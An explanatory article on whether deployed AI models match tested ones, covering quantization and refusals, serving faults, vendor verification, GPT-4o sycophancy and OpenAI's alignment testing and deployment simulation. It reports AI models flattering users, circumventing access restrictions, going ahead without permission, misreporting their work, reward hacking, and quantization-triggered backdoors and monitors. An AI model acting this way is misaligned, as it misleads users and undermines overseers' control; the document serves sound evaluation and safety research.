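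Kaya then tested whether any errors of the same size would have had the same effect. The rounding error is the difference between each rounded weight and the original. In separate copies, Kaya shuffled these errors among nearby weights, replaced them with random noise of the same size, or reversed their signs. The shuffled and random errors changed behaviour in both directions, and the average change was close to zero. Reversing the signs appeared to reverse the effect, although neither reversed copy differed clearly from its original. The direction of the change therefore depended mostly on the pattern of rounding errors, so another compression method with the same number of bits could have a different effect.

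This may explain why studies of the same model can disagree. Kadadekar found that an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate 23 points lower than the original's, while Kaya's AWQ copy complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original. The two studies used different requests and may have rounded the weights differently. Both found that Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format, had little effect on how often models refused, but neither found a way to predict compression's effect on refusals from the number of bits.

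Attackers can exploit the same dependence. Kaya cites experiments in which Egashira and colleagues prepared models that behaved well at full precision but badly once a user quantized them. A safety test on the original weights would not have detected the problem.

Distillation can also change which requests a model refuses, but measurements of rounding cannot show how often this happens. A distilled production model therefore needs its own refusal tests, even if its quality matches the teacher's.

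### Anthropic's three serving faults

Uncompressed models can get worse too. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about poor answers. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in its serving system and said it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own software adjustments, and the company aims for equally good answers from all of them. The faults affected different servers and models:

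- **Requests sent to the wrong servers.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. Answers from these servers were worse.
- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.
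- **Lost words.** A change to how Claude selects tokens exposed a fault in the TPU compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choices. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

The first fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some had many, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. The fault affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's.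 Anthropic did not give equivalent figures for the other two faults.

The compiler fault began with rounding. Claude computed the probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler moved some later steps to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could be dropped. Such mismatches occur easily because 16-bit scores are coarse. In Felicio's 16-bit models, the top two tokens typically had exactly the same score at about one step in a hundred.

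Anthropic had found an instance of the problem in December 2024 and worked around it. In August 2025 it corrected the precision mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second error, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

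Anthropic tests its models on benchmarks, runs safety tests and releases changes to a small group first. It gave several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its final answer can still be correct. The test scores were noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and three overlapping faults produced contradictory complaints.

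The first fault would have been hard to see in an average. Suppose a misrouted request is 30 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, average accuracy falls by 0.24 points. Chance can easily move the score on a 1,000-question test by more than a point, so the fall would go unnoticed. Even in the worst hour, the average would fall by only 4.8 points, although the affected users would see a much worse model.

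Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. Testing live servers is the more important change for catching misrouted requests, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server would miss the problem.

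### The same weights on other companies' servers

Anthropic controls both its models and most of the software around them. Companies that run someone else's open-weight model have to work out much of this for themselves, and small mistakes can be very damaging.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a case. vLLM is a widely used free program for running language models, and an engineer tried it with Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test consisted of 4,000 requests, many of which called for the model to use a tool such as a search engine. Moonshot's two official services produced 1,286 and 1,301 valid tool calls. The same model on vLLM produced 218.

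The engineer found three causes. vLLM left out the end-of-prompt marker that signals the start of the model's answer, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. It also turned empty messages into a stray piece of code in the prompt, and it rejected usable tool calls if their labels were in a slightly unexpected format. After Moonshot and the engineer corrected the prompt format, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

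Another 318 calls were still invalid, some because the model called tools that the request did not include. Moonshot's own service runs additional software that blocks such calls. The service's near-perfect record therefore depended on both the model and this software, but customers who downloaded the weights got only the model.

Server settings also affect a model's scores. In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition, using several companies' services. Willison (2025) reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that six services scored 93.3 per cent, Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0 and one called CompactifAI scored 36.7. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models and had advertised that they "retain original accuracy". Azure scored lower because it ran an old version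 of vLLM that ignored requests for high reasoning effort and always used medium. Microsoft corrected this, and Azure's score rose to 93.3 per cent within days.

### Are small numerical differences harmless?

Engineers could argue that these were mistakes and that ordinary rounding is harmless, because its errors are tiny and help as often as they hurt. Kaya's results for 8-bit copies partly support this. When Kaya supplied the first words of the answer, only 7 to 35 per cent of the copies' answers matched the original's token for token, and the judge's verdict changed for 3 to 10 per cent of requests. But the overall rate of harmful answers changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

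Small errors can cause such widespread rewording. If compression changes one token in a hundred, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one change, and everything after the first change can differ. Most of the new answers will be about as good as the old ones. Kaya's results suggest that a developer can use good 8-bit copies to estimate how often the original refuses, but that the copies can't replace the original when a customer needs the same answer every time.

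However, using more bits does not guarantee that a compressed model will keep the original's answers. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, one 8-bit method, which rounds the model's intermediate results as well as its weights, changed 36 per cent of Yi-34B's right answers.

The claim that errors help as often as they hurt can be false for refusals at 4 bits, as it was for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Refusals can also change even when quality barely does. Kaya made a version of Llama-3.2-3B with only half the rounding error, and it gave harmless text almost the same probabilities as the original did. It would probably have passed an ordinary quality check, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was 5.8 points lower than the original's.

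Small numerical differences also matter when software turns them into an all-or-nothing decision, as Anthropic's software did when it dropped the most probable token. The largest failure on Kimi K2 came from the prompt's format, which a comparison of the weights would not have revealed. The size of a numerical change predicts its effect poorly, so outsiders who want to check a service compare its answers.

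### Testing whether two models are the same

Customers can rarely inspect the weights behind a service. If the model is open-weight, though, they can run a trusted copy and compare the two statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted a standard method, the two-sample test, for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. The main experiments used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model had to continue.
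2. Collect answers of up to 50 tokens from the trusted copy and from the service, with the same settings. Ten answers per prompt from each gives 250 answers on either side.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart the two sets of answers are.
5. Compare the trusted copy with itself 1,000 times to find out how large a discrepancy chance alone produces. If the service's discrepancy is larger than 95 per cent of these, conclude that it is running something different.

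If r and r′ are two answers from the trusted copy, s and s′ are two from the service, and k is the number of matching positions, the discrepancy is:

average k(r, r′) + average k(s, s′) − 2 × average k(r, s)

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 5 positions on average, two from the service match at 6, and one from each match at 4.5. The discrepancy is 5 + 6 − (2 × 4.5) = 2. If both sides ran the same model, all three averages would be about 5 and the discrepancy would be about zero. Customers can run the test on prompts from their own work because they don't need to know the correct answers.

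Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected compression or a hidden watermark 77.4 per cent of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It also detected a small amount of extra training more than half the time, even when that training used only code and the test used only Wikipedia text.

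They then tested 31 services that nine companies offered in the summer of 2024, each running one of four Llama models. A service passed if its answers matched those from either the full-precision or the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed, including every one from the search company Perplexity. One of Perplexity's services differed about as much as an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

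A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why, or whether they are worse. On a set of programming tasks, larger discrepancies were only moderately correlated with larger differences in accuracy. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper disclosed this connection and stated that the company had no advance knowledge of the work.

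Later research suggests the test is less dependable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, and often only about 5 per cent, which is no better than its false alarm rate. The paper also found large discrepancies between copies of the same model running on different software. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), how easily an outsider can detect compression depends on the model and the prompts.

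A service may also add its own instructions to each request. *AgentProv* (2026) sent prompts to nine services, and five reported more tokens than it had sent. A text comparison could mistake the effect of such hidden instructions for a different model. *AgentProv* instead compares which tools the model chooses, a method that was less sensitive to short additions. But *CertClaim* (2026) warns that a provider's instructions and settings may change these choices too. An honest company that adjusts its product can therefore fail an audit meant to detect cheating.

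Whether a company changed the weights or only the hidden instructions matters a great deal to a customer accusing it of fraud. It matters less to a customer who wants to know whether earlier test results still apply, because hidden instructions that change the answers may make those results out of date even if the weights are the same.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of closed models such as Claude, but they can save a service's answers and test later ones against them. This can show that something has changed since the first sample, but not that the first sample came from the model described in the developer's safety documents.

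Cryptographic proof offers a stronger check if the provider cooperates. The provider proves, without revealing the weights, that it ran the promised computation. Older methods were far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite one that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this computation by checking only a small, selected share of requests, and report that their method reduces the number of requests a service can handle by less than 1 per cent.

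### Moonshot's vendor checks

Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to check how other companies serve their models, since customers may blame the model for a vendor's mistakes. In 2025 Moonshot published the K2 Vendor Verifier, the test that the vLLM engineer used. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explained that Kimi K2's performance varied between vendors and that customers could not easily check this.

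The check sends a vendor the same requests that Moonshot sent to its official service. It compares when the two use a tool and checks whether the vendor's tool calls are valid. The repaired vLLM version, for example, used a tool in 85 per cent of the cases where the official service did, and 82 per cent of its tool calls were in cases where the official service also made one. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 84 per cent.

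Using the official service as the standard makes sense for finding mistakes, but it is also convenient for Moonshot, which competes with the vendors it is checking. A vendor whose tool calls differed from Moonshot's would score lower even if its calls were better.

A successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, accompanied the later model Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd test results users had reported to wrong settings for how the model selects tokens. The developers made their own service enforce the correct settings, but then found further differences between vendors, which they called "widespread".

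The new version has six parts. It first checks that the vendor applies the required settings, then tests the model on reading text in images, answering questions about images, mathematics, tool use and programming. The mathematics test requires very long answers, because short ones can hide damage from compression. Running all six parts takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to new models to help them find mistakes before customers do.

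These checks reveal more than a two-sample test about what has gone wrong. A vendor that fails only the image tests, for example, can start by examining how its system handles images. But the checks also require more requests to the vendor. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), the Kimi check needs 4,000, while a single test by Gao and colleagues' method needs 200 to 250. A dishonest vendor could also learn to recognise a fixed set of questions and send only those to an uncompressed copy.

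None of the six parts measures refusals. A copy like the ones Kadadekar found, which still worked well but had stopped refusing many harmful requests, could pass all six. Moonshot could test for this by adding a few hundred harmful and harmless requests and comparing how often the vendor and the official service refuse each kind.

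## When the tested model is the one deployed: GPT-4o's 2025 update and OpenAI's internal agents

A developer that releases the same model it tested does not have to show that two models resemble each other. If the three premises behind a test result each have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, making the resemblance between models certain raises the chance that all three hold from 73 to 81 per cent. But the tests can still measure the wrong things, and real use can still differ from the tests. OpenAI ran into these problems with an update to ChatGPT in 2025 and with a model its own staff used in 2026.

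### How training made GPT-4o flatter its users

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had released five major updates to the model since May 2024, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. For each update, engineers often tested many small adjustments to the training separately, then combined them into one new version and evaluated it for launch. According to OpenAI, users received the same version that passed this review in April 2025.

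OpenAI wanted the April update to make better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users and newer data. In post-training, several reward signals score the model's answers, for example on whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

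Each change had looked beneficial alone. To see how such changes could do harm together, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, the total rewards are:

- honest answer: 0.8 + 0.5w
- flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one when w is above 0.5. A change that raises w from 0 to 0.3 leaves the honest answer ahead, 0.95 to 0.87. A second change of the same size raises w to 0.6 and puts the flattering answer ahead, 1.14 to 1.10. Engineers who tested each change alone would therefore have missed the problem.

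### What the tests and trials showed

OpenAI did test the combined version, and most of the results were good:

- It generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and false statements, but mainly to track progress.
- In a live trial, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
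- Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported.

None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

The live trial came closest to real use, because people were asking their own questions. But it measured approval, which flattery tends to increase. Suppose 5 per cent of conversations concern personal decisions, and in those conversations users approve of 60 per cent of honest answers and 80 per cent of flattering ones. Replacing the honest answers with flattering ones would raise overall approval by one percentage point, if nothing else changed. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident that the update was an improvement.

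In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records that someone enjoyed praise for a business plan, but not the regret they may feel later, after spending their savings.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a version that scored well because a few experts felt uneasy about it. It launched the version and later called this "the wrong call".

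### The flattery in use, and the rollback

The update reached all users on 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI later said that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

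By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, the quickest way to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI could restore that version because it had kept the weights, and it already knew how the version behaved with real users.

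OpenAI released the same model it had tested, so a resemblance metric comparing the two would have given no warning. Comparing the update with the previous version of GPT-4o might have revealed the change in tone, but someone would still have had to judge whether the new tone was worse, as the expert testers had tried to do.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also planned trials in which volunteers could give detailed feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates in future. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists additions to its system cards for incremental updates, including one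 dated 29 October 2026.

### A model that worked for longer than its tests

In 2026 OpenAI began using a model internally before it was ready for the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring. In several cases, it exceeded its instructions or got around access restrictions to complete a task. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

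Task length helps to explain why the tests missed it. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step, a violation will occur in about 5 per cent of 50-step tests but in more than 99 per cent of 5,000-step tasks. The real risk may rise even faster with length, because the steps are not independent. Earlier models usually stopped when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

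OpenAI used the incidents to build new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because each action can look acceptable on its own. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had found no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

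The replays are better evidence about the safeguards than about the model. They covered only known kinds of failure, and OpenAI notes that the model did not always attempt the same thing again. The extra training also meant that staff got back a slightly different model from the one OpenAI had first tested. A developer that tests the model it plans to deploy and then fixes its faults has a new candidate, and has to decide which tests to repeat.

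Internal use also reveals little about rare failures. If a model completes 10,000 independent sessions without a serious failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a product with a million sessions a day would have about 300 serious failures daily, even with identical weights. In *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, OpenAI says that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that its researchers do different work from other users.

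### Internal use is already deployment

For the staff who rely on it, a model in internal use is already a production model. METR, the independent evaluator, drew out the consequences for testing in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025. Tests before public release suit products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers. A powerful AI model can endanger other people while it is still inside the company, in three ways:

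1. Thieves could steal the weights and use the model for harm.
2. Employees could misuse it, perhaps in secret.
3. The model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers.

A test just before public release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR therefore recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, if not sooner, and forecast the capabilities of models they have not yet trained. It also called for stronger security, internal monitoring and whistleblower protection. Testing alone would not be enough, because someone can still steal a model after its developer has stopped using it.

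Internal use can last weeks or months, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some models may never leave the company, so tests run only before a public release would never cover them. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios in November 2026 that parts of the next generation might stay inside the laboratories, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

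METR has tried an alternative that does not depend on release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledges that wanting to keep good relations with them affected some of its judgements.

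A developer that follows METR's advice needs to test a model both before internal use and before release. METR considers pre-release tests necessary to prevent misuse by customers. Earlier tests can't replace them, because a model often receives more training between internal use and release. The early results then describe an older checkpoint, which was the difficulty with o1.

By September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it required models to pass an alignment evaluation before it used them internally, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Alignment here means how far a model behaves as its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

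### GPT-6.1 Astra and the case for testing the candidate

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained why in a Wall Street Journal interview carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model wrote better than its predecessors and completed more difficult tasks without help, but it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

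GPT-6 Astra had done better than earlier models on OpenAI's alignment tests, so someone who assumed that its update would behave much the same would probably have expected GPT-6.1 to pass. OpenAI found the faults by testing GPT-6.1 directly.

A bad result is also harder to dismiss when it comes from the release candidate. Nobody could blame GPT-6.1 Astra's results on an earlier checkpoint, as an OpenAI employee had done with o1's. Good results are harder to dismiss too, because the evidence from automated tests, outside experts, staff and early customers is all about the same model. If a fault appears after release, the developer can reproduce it on the weights it tested and look for what the tests missed.

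The GPT-4o update showed that a developer can test the model it plans to deploy and release it despite warnings. The later decision differed because OpenAI had measured the problem and was willing to act on the result. In 2025 it had promised to treat deception, among other faults, as grounds for stopping a launch.

Jain gave no scores in the published interview, so outsiders can't judge how sound the decision was or tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed narrowly or badly. Jain did describe a trade-off: a model that stops to ask permission too often is "lazy" and leaves work unfinished, and GPT-6.1 had improved on laziness. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also reports Jain as saying that the bar is particularly high for models released to users. A model could therefore fail this standard and still be acceptable to OpenAI for internal use,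 which is the situation that worries METR.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reported that OpenAI hoped to build later models from the same base. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation. According to its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

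### What this choice costs

A developer that repeatedly tests and repairs a model gradually fits it to the tests. If a model has 20 faults and the tests can detect 10 of them, training away those 10 produces a model that passes every test but still has 10 faults. New tests built from real incidents help, but they also lose some of their value once the developer has trained against them. Using a separate development model for most of the experiments avoids part of this problem.

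Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* makes a related criticism of OpenAI's long-running model. It praises the company for pausing access and publishing the incidents, but warns that correcting one fault after another can leave the underlying cause in place. OpenAI's evidence that its new tests were useful is that models which improved on them also behaved more safely in use. This suggests the tests are a good guide to the faults they cover, but Mowshowitz is worried about faults that have not yet appeared. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks evaluators to examine whether training may be suppressing the evidence of worse misbehaviour.

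Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes a passing score even harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so such a test can help a developer choose the safer of two candidates even if it gives the wrong failure rate for both.

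Running the tested model can also be expensive if the developer has not distilled or compressed it. If the developer tested the model with monitors, the product may need them too. OpenAI uses tools to check all of Astra's work for signs of misalignment, as it does internally. The *Safety overview* says this comes at "significant compute cost". In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

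A model that staff use early may not have finished its safety training, and some internal versions have had their guardrails removed on purpose. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that versions of OpenAI's models without guardrails broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such accidents to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who were not passengers. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, which means the internal versions were more dangerous to outsiders than the products it had prepared for release.

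Delaying internal use until safety training is complete would reduce this danger, but the developer would then discover faults like those of the long-running model later, with less time to correct them. Each correction changes the weights, so a developer that wants to release exactly what it tested must at some point stop training, run the full set of tests and accept or reject the result.

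## OpenAI's deployment simulation: forecasting behaviour before release

A developer that releases exactly the weights it tested must still guess how people will use them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI in 2026, describes deployment simulation, a method that replaces most of the usual test questions with real conversations. OpenAI takes conversations that people have had with its current model and has the candidate for release write the next reply. OpenAI then uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the candidate will misbehave after release.

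Ordinary tests, besides relying on unusually difficult requests, cover only the faults that someone thought to look for.

### The five steps

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave while people are still using GPT-5.2.

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2, after software has removed identifying details. It cuts each one off after a message from the user. The part that remains, called the prefix, may include several earlier messages and replies.
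2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the instructions of the AI grader that detects each one, and counts the cases. If the grader finds hateful content in 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
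5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the results with the forecasts.

The last step can show that the forecasts were wrong. Behaviour after release can't contradict a score of 94 per cent on a set of difficult prompts, because such a score is not a prediction about ordinary use.

OpenAI simulates only one reply per conversation, so the method does not capture how a user would respond to the new model over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

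### Four models and twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded corporate accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results may not hold for those uses.

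OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate, or harmful treatment of users, such as encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, but not entirely before the release.

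OpenAI compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was its existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

### Forecasting the direction of change

Challenging Prompts covers nine kinds of prohibited content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

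Excluding extremism narrows the gap, with the simulation scoring 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the results could not be used to predict the direction of change. This is still a weakness of Challenging Prompts as a forecasting method, since the simulation did detect the changes in extremism.

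When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 9, so neither was much better than chance.

### Forecasting the rate

To judge how close a forecast came, the researchers used the symmetric multiplicative error:

error = the larger of (forecast ÷ real rate) and (real rate ÷ forecast)

The error is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000 and the real rate is 20, the error is 2. Ratios suit rare misbehaviour better than differences do, because a rise from 1 to 11 per 100,000 is far more alarming than a rise from 300 to 310. The researchers add half a case to each count before dividing, because a count of zero would otherwise make the error infinite.

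OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5. Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 concealed its uncertainty about 67 times as often as it gave unsafe help with self-harm, and for GPT-5.2 the ratio was about 48. Predicting that common faults will stay common is therefore enough to get a high correlation. On the paper's figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, and the old rates from GPT-5.2 correlate with them at about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

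### The hypothesis that failed

The researchers' main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but it did not. Although the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66 per cent of the time.

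These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of forecast | Error if no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
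| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The scoring rule for the registered test gives most weight to large misses on common faults. The simulation forecast lies about tools well and fabricated facts poorly, and the effects of these two results on the score almost exactly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

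The simulation predicted the rate more accurately than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows before the release which rates will change, so a developer can't trust the simulation only in those cases.

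The researchers reported two errors of their own. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. They also found an error in the estimates from Challenging Prompts after they had seen the real rates. With both corrected, the simulation's estimates were closer to the real rates than those from Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). Because of the late correction, they do not treat this result as confirming their second hypothesis.

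### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

When the researchers had GPT-5.1 continue old GPT-5 conversations, the automated audit found the new fault. OpenAI could therefore have discovered it before release, even though it did not appear in GPT-5's replies. The evidence is encouraging but limited to one fairly common fault that OpenAI already knew about when it ran the audit.

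The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of the fault per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In 700,000 conversations, that would mean about 246 cases rather than the predicted 12. The fault was about three times as common as in GPT-5.2, which had a rate of 11.0, but the forecast had implied that it would become much rarer.

Two things could cause such a miss. The simulated environment might differ from the real ChatGPT, or people might ask GPT-5.4 different things from what they had asked GPT-5.2. To separate the two, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it answer its own past conversations again. In this replay, both the model and the users' messages are the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any difference from the real rate comes from the environment. The replay also differs from the original forecast only in the conversations,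 so comparing these two shows the effect of a shift in what users ask. The ratios multiply:
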